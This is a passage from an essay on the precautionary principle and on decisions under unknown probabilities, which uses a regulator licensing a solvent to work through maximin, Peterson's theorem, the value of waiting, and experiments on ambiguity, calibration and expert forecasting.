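All these methods treat the incidents as repeated draws from the same source, so their order doesn't matter. A new technology breaks this assumption. When the solvent is first licensed, it has no log. The regulator could borrow the log for older solvents, but then she would be assuming that the new one causes surprises about as often, which is doubtful because its residue is unlike any before it. Even after a few years, more factories will be using it for more purposes, so last year's incidents may be a poor guide to next year's. Schipper hopes that such formulas could be applied to human inventions in general, and cites the philosopher Nick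 Bostrom, who compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. But each invention changes what people can invent next, so it is far from clear that the urn stays the same between draws.

The harm also has to appear in the log soon enough to be useful. Mesothelioma usually appears decades after someone breathes in asbestos, so a log of the first ten years would have contained hardly any cases. The estimate also depends on how finely the office sorts its incidents. If it had used broader categories and only two of them had contained a single incident, the same 200 incidents would have given an estimate of 1% instead of 5%.

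Even if the 5% is exactly right, it doesn't measure how much harm a new kind of incident would do. The Good-Turing rule counts a new way of spilling paint and a hole in the ozone layer as one new kind each. If a new kind of incident does 1 unit of harm on average, the chance of one adds 0.05 units to the expected loss from the next incident. If the average is 10,000 units, that chance adds 500. The office could look up how much harm the ten one-off incidents did, but the average may depend mainly on a rare disaster that hasn't happened yet.

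## Formal arguments over whether ignorance justifies unlimited precaution

A regulator who can't estimate how likely a harm is, or how bad the next surprise will be, could follow maximin and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Licensing the solvent is worth 10 units if it is harmless and −30 if it damages livers, while refusing is worth 0, so under maximin she refuses. She would still refuse if the possible loss were 1 unit and the possible benefit a million. Hardly anyone defends maximin in that form, so its supporters have tried to restrict it to cases where it makes sense.

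### Rawls's conditions and Gardiner's principle

In 1971 the philosopher John Rawls used maximin in an argument about justice. He imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what place they would have in it. He thought three features of their situation made maximin reasonable, but he called it a rule of thumb for special circumstances. Stephen Gardiner built a precautionary principle on the same features in 2006 and added a fourth condition. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* presents the result, a person should follow maximin if:

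- She can't know how likely the outcomes are, or her knowledge of this is extremely insecure.
- She cares relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects could have outcomes she finds unacceptable.
- The outcomes she considers are "realistic", so that only credible threats count.

Gardiner imagines a choice between two options. One leads to either winning $100 or being shot, and the other to either winning $50 or getting a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the odds would be foolhardy to risk her life for an extra $50. Gardiner thinks climate change is similar, because its harms are hard to predict and may be catastrophic, while the cost of stabilising emissions is large but manageable.

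These conditions limit precaution. If factory workers badly need a replacement for the old solvent, the regulator cares about the gains and can't use the principle to refuse the licence. But Aldred (2013) interpreted the condition about gains to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. On that reading, the limit mostly disappears, because a government would have to give up any benefit, however large, to avoid a realistic chance of disaster.

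Maximin doesn't always favour intervention, either. The encyclopedia takes an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson in which a lake seems to be dying. Scientists disagree about whether adding iron acetate would save it, and the iron would harm animals that drink the water. If the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5, the outcomes are:

| | Only iron can save the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
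|---|---|---|---|
| **Add iron** | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| **Do nothing** | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin one does nothing, because the worst result of doing nothing is −12 and the worst result of adding iron is −17. Another rule, minimax regret, compares each result with the best that was possible in the same situation. Adding iron falls short of that best result by at most 5, while doing nothing can fall short by 7, so under this rule one adds iron. Hansson considered maximin the cautious choice, while the economists Chisholm and Clarke preferred minimax regret. Neither rule uses probabilities, and "better safe than sorry" doesn't settle which one to follow.

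### Does "realistic" bring probability back?

Roser objected that "realistic" only means "not highly improbable". David Resnik, who defends a different precautionary principle, offers a possible reply. He calls a threat plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, such as a precedent or an analogy with a known case. According to the encyclopedia, he thinks people can accept a threat as plausible while considering it nearly impossible. A regulator could then check, without estimating a probability, whether anyone has a credible argument that the residue harms fish.

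This procedure is workable, but it doesn't rescue Gardiner's condition. If plausible threats include some that are all but impossible, maximin again requires her to give up large benefits to avoid them. If she leaves those threats out, she is judging how probable they are. Precedents and analogies also matter to her mainly as evidence that a harm is more likely. Roser therefore seems right.

Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that people who disregard risks below some probability will either ignore things they shouldn't, such as somebody's certain death, or need more information than ordinary people have. Suppose a chemical is sure to kill one person in a city of a million, but nobody knows whom. Many regulators would consider each resident's one-in-a-million risk negligible, even though someone will certainly die.

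The realism condition matters most for unconceived possibilities. Nobody can give a scientific argument for a particular harm that nobody has described, so the solvent's third harm fails Resnik's test. If the regulator argues that "some unlisted harm" is realistic because CFCs and BSE brought such harms, she is using past surprises as evidence for the catch-all hypothesis, as a Bayesian would. Gardiner's principle therefore works, at best, for Knightian uncertainty, where people can list the outcomes.

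Dropping the realism condition wouldn't help her. If she counts every conceivable and inconceivable harm, neither granting nor refusing the licence has a worst outcome, because she can always suppose something worse. Maximin then gives her no reason to prefer either option. To justify a ban by ignorance, she would have to count the unimagined harms of the new solvent and leave out those of the old one.

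### Sunstein's four objections

Cass Sunstein defends a limited form of maximin. He considers four objections to using it under Knightian uncertainty, and thinks each is stronger than the one before.

Sunstein thinks the weakest objection is that the argument for maximin is trivial. If people can remove a possible catastrophe for a dollar, of course they should pay, and they don't need a theory to see that. Sunstein accepts this, but adds that real precautions are rarely so cheap. A government that applied maximin to climate change would make energy far more expensive and probably increase poverty. The interesting question is therefore whether to follow maximin when it is expensive, and he doubts that the case for doing so is obvious.

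Economists also objected that only someone with infinite risk aversion would follow maximin. Suppose one option has a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and a tiny chance of something terrible. The other has a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin selects the second option, which seems absurd. Sunstein says this objection is wrong because the example gives probabilities, and the argument for maximin applies only when there are none. He is right about that, but his reply defends maximin only while the regulator knows almost nothing. Once she can say that the chance of liver damage is at most 5%, the licence is worth at least 10 − 0.05 × 40 = 8 units on average, so granting it is better even under the worst-expectation rule. Sunstein concedes that the objection has some force when people know that a probability lies within a low range.

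Sunstein rejects the next objection, Friedman's claim that Knightian uncertainty does not exist. He largely accepts the last one, that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare in regulation, but thinks some current problems are exceptions. He also remarks that the examples Gardiner and Elster had used for maximin, genetically modified crops and nuclear power, now look badly out of date.

Sunstein's own example is a stronger argument against using maximin as a general rule than these objections are. Suppose a society faces 10, 20 or 1,000 hazards that might be catastrophic, with no known probabilities. It also faces as many others that could be extremely bad but not catastrophic, with probabilities from 1% to 90%. Removing any hazard is expensive. Under maximin, the society spends without limit on the possible catastrophes and may have no money left to prevent an extremely bad event that is 90%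 likely.

Maximin may not even justify the spending. If the society can afford to remove only three of ten equally terrible hazards, its worst possible outcome is still a catastrophe. Unless several catastrophes together are worse than one, strict maximin gives the society no reason to remove any.

Sunstein concludes that regulators should ask how much worse the worst outcome is than the alternatives, and how much they would lose by avoiding it. Suppose a technology could bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million at worst. Under maximin, regulators would ban it, but Sunstein would allow it if a $10 million loss is not serious. He presents this as a rough comparison of costs and benefits that needs no probabilities. Yet if these are the only two outcomes, allowing the technology has the higher expected value unless the loss is more than 99.5% likely. His advice is sensible because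 nobody believes the loss is that likely, so it relies on an easy probability judgment.

### Risks on every side

Twenty years earlier, Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* had attacked stronger forms of the principle. Some of these require whoever creates a risk to prove that the activity is safe. A statement from a 1998 meeting of scientists, officials and activists at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, puts the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity. Sunstein called such rules paralysing because every option creates some risk. For example, a regulator deciding whether to replace a solvent can't prove that either the old one or the new one is safe.

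Sunstein offers a psychological explanation for why so many people think the precautionary principle gives clear advice. People mind losses more than they value equal gains, so a new danger bothers them more than a missed benefit. They tend to assume that nature is benign, and they notice dangers that come easily to mind. They may also focus on how bad an outcome is and neglect its probability, or overlook the side effects of regulation. These habits make some risks more conspicuous than others, so the principle seems to favour one course of action. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, likewise argues that precaution about nuclear power should consider climate risk and energy security as well as safety.

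Sunstein's argument refutes a rule that forbids every option carrying an unproven risk, but not precaution that compares options, because some options have larger or more credible dangers than others. The regulator might reasonably think the new solvent is more likely to have an unlisted harm, since people have used the old one for decades. That would be a reason for some precaution, but she would have to weigh it against the old solvent's known harms.

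Quiggin (2004) instead argued that precaution can have a formal basis because people's models of a decision are incomplete. Ignorance matters here because an analyst who knows that her model leaves things out has a reason to distrust its result. But her model of refusing the licence is incomplete too. To favour refusal, she would again need to think that her omissions about granting the licence are worse than those about refusing it.

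### Peterson's theorem

The philosopher Martin Peterson went further in 2006 and claimed to have proved that the precautionary principle is incoherent as a rule for choosing between actions. His theorem doesn't require numerical probabilities. A person only has to rank outcomes by how good and how likely they are, and to regard some of them as "fatal", meaning catastrophic. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, lists the premises of the stronger version of the theorem:

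- **Precaution:** If two options could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, and one is sufficiently more likely to do so, she prefers the other. She may ignore negligible chances.
- **Trade-offs:** If a good outcome becomes more likely at the expense of a better one, some non-negligible fall in the chance of a fatal outcome makes up for it exactly. Peterson called this the Archimedean condition.
- **Dominance:** If one option turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, she doesn't prefer the other.
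- **Ordering:** She can compare any two options, and if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she prefers X to Z.

Peterson proved that nobody can satisfy all four. Since the other premises seemed reasonable to him, he rejected precaution.

Stefánsson's *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (2018) proves a stronger result. Suppose "sufficiently more likely" means a difference of at least 5 percentage points. The regulator can grant one of three licences, which allow increasing amounts of solvent and carry a 1%, 4% and 7% chance of catastrophe respectively. Each increase brings large benefits, so she considers the 4% licence at least as good as the 1% licence, and the 7% licence at least as good as the 4% one. She should then consider the 7% licence at least as good as the 1% licence. But these two differ by 6 points, so the precaution premise requires her to prefer the 1% licence. Expected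 utility avoids the contradiction because it counts every percentage point of risk, including those in the small steps.

Boyer-Kassem accepts Peterson's logic but rejects his premises. He objects that the theorem requires a list of possible outcomes, whereas Stirling and others consider precaution most important when nobody has a complete list. He also argues that the trade-off premise contradicts the idea behind precaution, which is that some outcomes are too bad for ordinary benefits to make up for, so the clash between the two premises is unsurprising.

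His remaining objection is that Peterson's precaution premise looks only at the most likely fatal outcome of each option. In his example, a team must repair a leaking nuclear power plant in one of two ways, without knowing exactly what is wrong with it. With probabilities added, the example might look like this:

| | One kind of leak (70%) | Another kind (10%) | Five further kinds (about 4% each) |
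|---|---|---|---|
| **Repair X** | Leak repaired | Leak repaired | Team dies |
| **Repair Y** | Leak repaired | Team dies | Leak repaired |

The team has a 20% chance of dying with X and a 10% chance with Y, so any cautious person would choose Y. But Peterson's premise favours X, because the 20% is divided among several fatal possibilities, none more likely than about 4%, while the 10% belongs to a single one.

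Stefánsson reasonably answers that the five further kinds of leak lead to the same result under each repair, so an analyst should merge them into one possibility with a probability of 20%. The premise then favours Y. Boyer-Kassem replies that the team could die in different ways that are not equally bad, and that nobody has explained which of those possibilities to merge. Stefánsson accepts that the premise is suitable only when each option clearly has just one fatal outcome. But if a general precautionary rule implies the premise in those simple cases, a contradiction there is still a problem for the rule.

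Peterson (2017) defended his theorem in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*. He argued that it assumes nothing about what the decision-maker knows, only that someone with more information could rank the outcomes. But he agreed that the intuition behind the trade-off premise is at odds with precaution. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, took this as a decisive concession, because a person who rejects trade-offs contradicts only a premise she never accepted.

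He is right that the theorem doesn't show such a person to be incoherent. However, she avoids the contradiction by holding that no benefit can make up for a non-negligible increase in the chance of catastrophe, which is unlimited precaution. Stefánsson points out that most people don't believe this. For example, many scholars warn of catastrophic risks from AI, yet most people support AI research because of benefits such as fewer traffic deaths and better medical diagnoses. The theorem is most useful as a warning to moderate supporters of precaution, who accept some trade-offs but still want a separate rule for catastrophes.

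### Thresholds and weaker trade-offs

Stefánsson's version is harder to reject because it uses a weaker trade-off premise. Daniel Steel, a philosopher who defends the precautionary principle, had objected that people without numbers can't say which benefit "exactly" makes up for a greater risk. Stefánsson requires only that some benefit at least makes up for some increase in risk. People can accept this even if they can't put catastrophes and ordinary benefits on a common scale.

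A supporter of precaution could instead set a fixed limit, and prefer any option whose chance of catastrophe is below it to any option above it. This avoids the contradiction in the ordering of the three licences, but Stefánsson shows that it can give conflicting answers when a person divides a decision into parts. Someone who would rather live in Boston than in Miami in every season should normally prefer Boston for the whole year, but a fixed limit can violate this principle. If the limit is 1% and ten chemicals each bring an independent 0.3% chance of catastrophe, a regulator can approve each one separately but not all ten, because together they bring a chance of about 3%. To apply the limit consistently, she would have to consider every chemical she will ever receive at the same time.

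In *Comment*, Boyer-Kassem challenged the scope of these results by drawing on judgment aggregation theory, which studies how groups can consistently combine their members' opinions. Stefánsson himself says that his results do not apply if a person can't say even that one outcome is more likely than another, though he thinks people are almost never in that position. He also thinks nobody has yet formulated a plausible and precise decision rule, cautious or otherwise, for people who know that their list of outcomes is incomplete.

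Stewart's *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2024) extends Peterson's theorems to people who can't compare every pair of likelihoods or values. His version of the trade-off premise requires only one pair of options in which the riskier is acceptable even though it is sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe. This directly contradicts a precaution premise that always forbids the riskier option in such pairs, so the result is not very surprising, but it clarifies what each side must give up.

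Stewart also offers a compromise. The regulator first uses E-admissibility to narrow her options, then applies the worst-expectation rule to those that remain. If her probability of liver damage runs from 0.05 to 0.40, both granting and refusing the licence pass the first step, and she refuses the licence at the second. If the range is 0.02 to 0.10, only granting it passes the first step. She can therefore refuse as a precaution only when refusal is best under some probability she takes seriously. But if her range for every harm runs from 0 to 1, she will still refuse everything that might do more harm than good. The philosopher Paul Bartha and his co-authors reverse the order, avoiding catastrophe first and maximising expected utility afterwards, which brings back the problem of benefits that can never outweigh a risk.

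### Aven's trigger for precaution

Precaution would also have a limit if it applied only in certain states of knowledge. Aven (2011), in *On Different Types of Uncertainties in the Context of the Precautionary Principle*, argued that uncertainty about a threat is not enough to justify using the precautionary principle, since almost every threat is uncertain. He proposed that the uncertainty must be "scientific". Stefánsson summarises this as meaning either that nobody can establish an accurate model for predicting the consequences, or that such a model exists but its inputs are very uncertain. For example, scientists may disagree about how an oil spill will affect fish.

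By this test, the precautionary principle applies to the solvent's residue if nobody can model what it does to fish. Not knowing the probabilities isn't enough. Boyer-Kassem infers that Aven would consider Peterson's theorem irrelevant, because it concerns cases where the principle doesn't apply.

Cox (2011), in *Clarifying Types of Uncertainty*, replied that "accurate" models and "small" uncertainties are hard to define. More uncertainty about a model's inputs can mean less uncertainty about its results. Suppose an epidemic grows if each patient infects more than one other person on average. If that average is estimated to be between 0.9 and 1.1, with every value equally likely, the probability of growth is 50%. If the range is instead 0.9 to 3, the probability is about 95%, although the input is much less certain. Cox also pointed out that a correct model with precise inputs may still predict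 some things badly, such as how long an epidemic will last.

Cox's last point, that a model can predict well without describing causes, matters even more to a regulator. Sales of the solvent might predict fish deaths accurately only because the same factories also release another poison, in which case banning the solvent would save no fish. Cox's criticisms mean that somebody has to judge whether a model is good enough for the decision at hand, though they don't make Aven's test useless. Steel similarly defines scientific uncertainty as the lack of an empirically well-confirmed model for the task, and he explicitly treats it as a matter of degree. A test of this kind can't sharply separate cases that call for precaution from cases that call for calculation.

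Stefánsson argued that scientific uncertainty in Aven's sense doesn't rule out comparing likelihoods. Nobody can list all the effects of solar geoengineering, but a policymaker may still have good reason to think it would make a climate catastrophe less likely. Such judgments can draw on partial data, general theories and experts, and ignoring them would waste useful information. Aven (2019) responded in the same issue of *Risk Analysis* with *Comments to Orri Stefánsson's Paper on the Precautionary Principle*.

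Aven's other work treats precaution as a special case. *The cautionary principle in risk management* (Aven, 2019) distinguishes the precautionary principle from a broader cautionary principle. *A risk and safety science perspective on the precautionary principle* (Aven, 2023) concludes that the precautionary principle is relevant only when the risks and uncertainties are considerable and scientific, and that people confuse it with the ordinary practice of giving weight to uncertainty. Aven thinks the principle can be compatible with decision analysis. His position is therefore far from the view that ignorance requires people to stop calculating, but it leaves open how much benefit they should give up once the principle applies.

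### Precaution as inquiry

Stirling can reply that most of these arguments attack a decision rule, while he proposes a way of investigating every option. The paralysis Sunstein describes doesn't follow, because a regulator can examine several risky options without forbidding them all. Peterson's theorem doesn't apply either, and Peterson allows that the principle might guide beliefs or how people set up decisions. The Health Council of the Netherlands, in *Prudent precaution* (2008), similarly treats precaution as a strategy for handling uncertainty carefully, and says that it doesn't necessarily mean keeping a product off the market.

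This is a good defence against the charge that precaution always means a ban. But the regulator has to end her inquiry at some point, and Stirling's account doesn't specify when. If she keeps the solvent off the market until nobody can think of another question, she has in practice banned it. US guidance in force until 2023 advised regulators to consider waiting when they lacked data, but warned that delay and further study also have costs. She needs a way to compare those costs with what she might learn.

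### The value of waiting

Expected utility can recommend caution even when the probability is precise. Suppose approving a product now brings benefits of 15 units, with a 10% chance that it also causes an irreversible loss of 100. The regulator could instead wait for a study that will reveal for certain whether the product is harmful. Waiting would reduce the benefit of a harmless product from 15 units to 12, and she would reject a harmful one.

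| | Harmless (90%) | Harmful (10%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Approve now** | 15 | 15 − 100 = −85 | 5 |
| **Wait for the study** | 12 | 0 | 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 |
| **Refuse for good** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She should wait, even though approving now has a positive expected utility and the product is probably harmless. If she could only approve or refuse, she should approve whenever the probability of harm is below 15%. If she can also wait, she should approve only if it is below about 3.4%. Even if she can only place the probability between 5% and 40%, waiting is better than approving or refusing at every value in that range.

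The case for waiting depends largely on the loss being irreversible. If she could withdraw the product in time to keep the loss to 10 units, approving now would be worth 15 − 0.1 × 10 = 14, and she shouldn't wait. In 1974, long before governments adopted the Rio Declaration, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed how uncertainty and irreversibility affect environmental decisions.

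But waiting is valuable only if she can learn something. Suppose the 10% chance of harm comes entirely from harms nobody has thought of, and the study tests only for known ones. She will then approve the product after the delay whether or not it is harmful, and waiting is worth 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × (12 − 100) = 2 units, less than the 5 from approving now. Assuming no false alarms, the study would have to detect at least 34% of harmful products to justify the delay. For the solvent's third harm, more standard laboratory tests might not reach that figure. The regulator could do better by licensing a single factory and monitoring the river below it, if the harm appears during the trial.

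## Experiments on unknown odds and on the accuracy of judgment

Ellsberg tried his urn problems on prominent theorists. Experimenters have since paid much larger groups to make such choices, and have measured how accurate people's probability estimates are. Several arguments for and against using probabilities depend on claims about people that these studies can test, though the results don't show what a reasonable person ought to do.

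### Is avoiding unknown odds a mistake?

Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, offered 142 people on a Canadian campus a bet on each of four urns. Every urn held ten balls, each red or black, and participants won a prize if they guessed the colour of the ball drawn. The prize was 2 Canadian dollars for 104 people and 20 for the other 38. Halevy asked each person the lowest price they would accept for each bet. Participants then received a random offer and sold only if it was higher than their price, so they had no reason to misstate that price.

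| Urn | Average price, $2 prize | Average price, $20 prize |
|---|---|---|
| Five red and five black | 1.06 | 8.37 |
| Unknown mix | 0.88 | 6.66 |
| A ticket numbered 0 to 10 sets how many are red | 0.93 | 7.25 |
| All red or all black, with equal chances | 0.95 | 7.74 |

People valued the unknown urn about 17% less than the first urn when the prize was small and 20% less when it was large. Only 28 of the 142 gave both the same price. (The other 114 include some who valued the unknown urn more highly.)

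The last two urns test whether people can work out their chance of winning when the odds are themselves set by a lottery. That chance is exactly one half in both of these urns and in the first, so anyone who does the arithmetic should give all three the same price. Only 23 people did, and 22 of them also gave that price to the unknown urn. Of the 119 who did not, 113 priced the unknown urn differently from the first. People who misprice a bet whose odds they could have worked out may be making the same mistake about the unknown urn.

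This helps the Bayesian reply by Al-Najjar and Weinstein, who attribute aversion to unknown odds to a habit of distrust. Halevy let people choose their own colour, so nobody could have rigged the urn against them, and anyone worried about the mix could have chosen by Raiffa's coin toss. Distrust would therefore have been unreasonable in this experiment, but people could easily have felt it out of habit.

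Halevy and Feltkamp had suggested another habit, which comes from facing many risks at once. Suppose two balls are drawn from the same urn, with the first put back before the second is drawn, and a person must bet on the same colour both times. Her chance of winning nothing is 25% with the first urn, 35% with the third and 50% with the fourth. If she dislikes risk, she has a good reason to prefer the first urn, much like the insurer whose experts disagreed. People may learn this rule from experience and then apply it to a single draw, where it serves no purpose.

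The data also count against the worst-expectation rule as a description of behaviour. In its usual form, the rule distinctively predicts that a person will give the same price to the three urns with known odds and a lower price to the unknown one. Only one of the 142 people did this. This is no argument against recommending the rule, because people can fail to follow a rule that they would do well to follow.

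Later experimenters found a weaker link between the two kinds of behaviour. According to *Experiments on compound risk in relation to simple risk*, most people who were indifferent to unknown odds still mishandled the compound lotteries. Almost a quarter of those who handled them correctly were not indifferent to unknown odds, and all of them were among the more quantitatively sophisticated participants. Berger and Bosetti (2016), in *Ellsberg re-revisited*, tested policy makers as well as students. When the compound odds were simple enough, most people worked them out correctly but still treated unknown odds differently. Poor arithmetic probably explains much of what Halevy saw, but it can't explain the choices of people who worked out the compound odds correctly.

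Some experiments may also understate how many people avoid unknown odds, because experimenters often pay for just one randomly selected decision. Someone who bets on red in one question and black in another then has an even chance overall, much as she would after Raiffa's coin toss, so she can accept both bets and appear indifferent. In *Randomize at your own Risk*, about half of the people who avoided unknown odds seem to have combined their decisions in this way. Halevy's design doesn't have this problem, because each person made one bet per urn and he paid for all four bets.

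### What people do after a surprise

Karni and Vierø proposed that when a new possibility turns up, the probabilities of the old ones should keep the same ratios to one another. *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people follow this rule. An earlier working paper by the same team describes two experiments in detail.

In the first, 344 students in Germany watched 20 draws from an urn in which 24 balls were worth 80 tokens and 36 were worth 190. They stated a probability for each prize. The experimenters then revealed a second urn, showed that it held balls with a new value, and tipped its contents into the first urn. The students stated their probabilities again.

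On average, the students reduced the two old probabilities by roughly 0.10 and 0.13, and the ratio between them hardly changed. In one of the four groups, 61 of 100 people shifted the ratio in the same direction, though only slightly. The finding is mostly about averages, since only 68 of 343 students kept their ratio exactly, while some of the rest raised it and others lowered it. This was also the easiest possible case for the rule, because nobody had removed any of the old balls and so students had no good reason to change the ratio. Becker and colleagues report that when the whole regime might have changed, people eventually replaced their old model with a completely different one. That fits Steele and Stefánsson's view that the ratio should stay fixed only when the new possibility is irrelevant to it.

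Few students in the experiment set aside any probability for prizes they hadn't seen. Their figures didn't have to add up to 1, but before the surprise 327 of the 344 left nothing over. The experimenters had warned 193 of them that balls with new values might be added at any point, and only 6 of those 193 left anything for a new prize. They may have reasonably taken the question to be about the urn as it stood. Still, the result suggests that a general warning about surprises isn't enough to make people include a catch-all hypothesis.

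The possibility of a surprise didn't frighten the students either. Those who had received the warning asked for about 135 to 138 tokens to give up a draw from the urn, while the others asked for about 110. In its 2023 conference slides, the team describes this as hope dominating fear, but adds that selling prices tend to be higher for more uncertain prospects. The students also had nothing to lose, since every ball was worth something, so people facing a new chemical might well react differently.

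In the second experiment, 174 students at Warwick Business School drew marbles from virtual urns without knowing which colours were inside. After each draw they gave a probability for every colour seen so far and for "any other". The old ratios again stayed roughly constant on average. The probability for "any other" fell as the draws went on, but about a third of the students still expected a new colour after 30 draws. When a new colour appeared, the students gave that colour and any further ones more probability in total than they had given to "any other". Some increase is reasonable after drawing something new, but the researchers connect it with a known bias, in which people give a possibility more probability once someone names it. A regulator with this bias would give her catch-all too little probability and then overreact when someone named a specific possibility, such as algae.

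The working paper concedes that it is virtually impossible to create an objectively unforeseeable event in a laboratory. A student who sees a ball worth 375 tokens learns a new number, but she already knew that balls could carry different numbers. The discovery that refrigerator gases destroy ozone changed people's ideas far more.

### Overconfidence and the surprise index

Psychologists test calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen, by asking questions with known answers. For example, they might ask a person for a range that she is 98% sure contains the length of the Nile. If she is well calibrated and answers many such questions, the true answer should fall outside her range 2% of the time. The percentage of true answers that fall outside the ranges is called the surprise index, and in the classic studies it was far above 2%.

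People do badly with narrower ranges too. The statistics blog post *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025) quotes a 1969 study by Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa, who asked for ranges with a 50% chance of containing the truth. About two thirds of the true values fell outside the ranges, when only half should have. Alpert and Raiffa thought telling people to widen their ranges wouldn't be enough, because the error varied so much between questions and individuals. An official who widened every range in Stirling's energy studies by the same amount would therefore leave some too narrow and make others too wide to be useful.

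*Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (2022) cites many later studies in which both single probabilities and ranges were mostly overconfident. But practice seems to help. *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review of research up to 1980, concluded that weather forecasters, who typically had years of experience assessing probabilities, were quite well calibrated. Forecasters also get feedback the next day, while a regulator may license a few solvents in her career and learn decades later whether any did harm.

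### Weighting experts by their record

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to find out which experts to trust. An analyst asks each expert to estimate the quantities a regulator needs, plus roughly ten others from the same field whose true values the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, the expert gives a middle estimate and a range that she is 90% sure contains the truth.

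Cooke scores the experts on the questions with known answers. The first score, statistical accuracy, measures how well the answers fit the expert's stated probabilities. With ten questions, about one answer should fall outside her 90% ranges. If four do, she has probably been overconfident, because the chance of four or more would be only about 1.3% if her ranges were right. The score also depends on whether the answers fall evenly above and below her middle estimates. The second score rewards narrow ranges, because an expert could otherwise do well by giving very wide ones. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight when combining their probabilities.

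*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) examined 49 such studies, with 530 experts and 580 questions. About three quarters of the experts failed the accuracy test at the usual 5% level. This supports Elster's warning about elicited numbers.

Experts may have bad days or unlucky questions. To test whether chance explained the differences between experts, Cooke and his colleagues randomly shuffled the answers among the experts in each panel 1,000 times. If the differences were only noise, the panel's average accuracy should have fallen in the top 5% of the shuffled results in about 2 or 3 of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. The differences in skill are therefore real, at least across the questions in a single study.

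As a harder test, the researchers calculated weights from 80% of the questions in each study and applied them to the rest. In 42 of the 49 studies, the weighted combination scored better than one that treated all experts equally. The improvement came from narrower ranges. On statistical accuracy alone, the weighted combination did slightly worse, averaging 0.43 against 0.54, although both are respectable scores. The weights can also be unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts, eight received some weight for at least one selection of questions, and for seven of them the weight ranged from none of the total to all of it, depending on the selection. Cooke and colleagues accept that the test supports the method but not any particular set of weights.

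Asking experts for ranges improved even the single best estimate. One panel of 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true answer was 200, but the average of their median estimates was 533. The median of their combined probability distributions was close to 200. Across all the studies, the typical error from averaging medians was 1.46 times the error from combining distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times the error from combining them with weights based on the experts' performance. So a regulator who wants only one number still has reason to ask experts how uncertain they are.

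These results give a practical answer to the objection that subjective probabilities are arbitrary, because an analyst can discard bad ones without first settling what probability is. But the test questions have to resemble the question that matters. Toxicologists who predict rat test results well may deserve more weight when they judge liver damage, and perhaps effects on fish. It is hard to devise questions that would show which of them best judges the probability of a harm nobody has listed.

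### Does a precise number help?

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion about a 30% chance of success. In their written report to President Kennedy, they called this "a fair chance", which he took to mean the odds were good. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) uses this story to introduce a large test of whether forecasters are more accurate when they use exact numbers.

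The researchers used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The 380 questions covered events such as elections and nuclear tests. The researchers scored each forecast by its squared error. A forecast of 0.6 scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. They then rounded each forecast to the midpoint of one of a few broad categories, to imitate phrases such as "likely" or "high confidence", and scored the forecasts again. The table gives the average increase in error from rounding. "Superforecasters" are the top 2% of performers from each year.

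| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters | Untrained people working alone | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two categories | 31% | 15% | 562% |
| Three categories | 12% | 6% | 236% |
| Seven equal categories | 1.9% | 0.5% | 40% |
| Seven unequal categories, as US intelligence recommended in 2015 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 6% |

Rounding reduced the accuracy of the best forecasters the most because their forecasts contained the most information. The percentage increases in their errors are very large partly because those errors were already small. For example, rounding a forecast of 2% to the middle of the lowest of seven equal categories turns it into about 7%. If the event doesn't happen, the squared error grows nearly thirteenfold, but only from 0.0004 to 0.005.

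This is good evidence against the view that numbers for one-off political events are uninformative. The volunteers had no table of frequencies for a North Korean nuclear test, yet information was lost when their probabilities were rounded. Keynes doubted such numbers, and his example was the prospect of a European war. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), a group that includes several of the same researchers, mention his doubts alongside their work on improving forecasts of unique events. Knight was right that businessmen can form useful judgments about unique cases.

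These results are weaker evidence against ranges. Rounding 3% and 12% to 7% discards a distinction that the forecasters could draw, whereas someone who gives a range of 3% to 12% is saying that she can't draw it. The results do show that many forecasters could draw finer distinctions than the usual phrases allow, so very wide ranges would have been a mistake on questions like these. But most people didn't use a very fine scale even when they were free to, and about three quarters of all forecasts were multiples of five percentage points.

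The gains from precision were also least reliable for improbable events. Across all forecasters, when estimates were below about 14%, rounding them to seven equal categories raised the average error by 3.4% but slightly improved the score on the typical question. Under a different scoring rule, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, rounding improved both the average and the typical score. Superforecasters tended to gain from precision even in this range. An ordinary expert's choice between 2% and 7% may therefore add little information, although a regulator's decision about an unlikely disaster could depend on it.

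The volunteers made their forecasts an average of 76 days before a question closed, and every question had to be precise enough for a judge to record the answer later. Friedman and colleagues say they can't tell from their data how precision affects accuracy over several years. Cooke's test questions also need answers that will be known soon. In 1970, the organisers of a tournament could have asked how many tonnes of CFCs manufacturers would sell in 1971 and scored every reply. They wouldn't have asked about the ozone layer, because nobody had yet connected it with CFCs. They could have added a question about "some serious harm not listed here", but for a hazard like asbestos they might have waited decades to score it.

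## Past risk estimates checked against what happened
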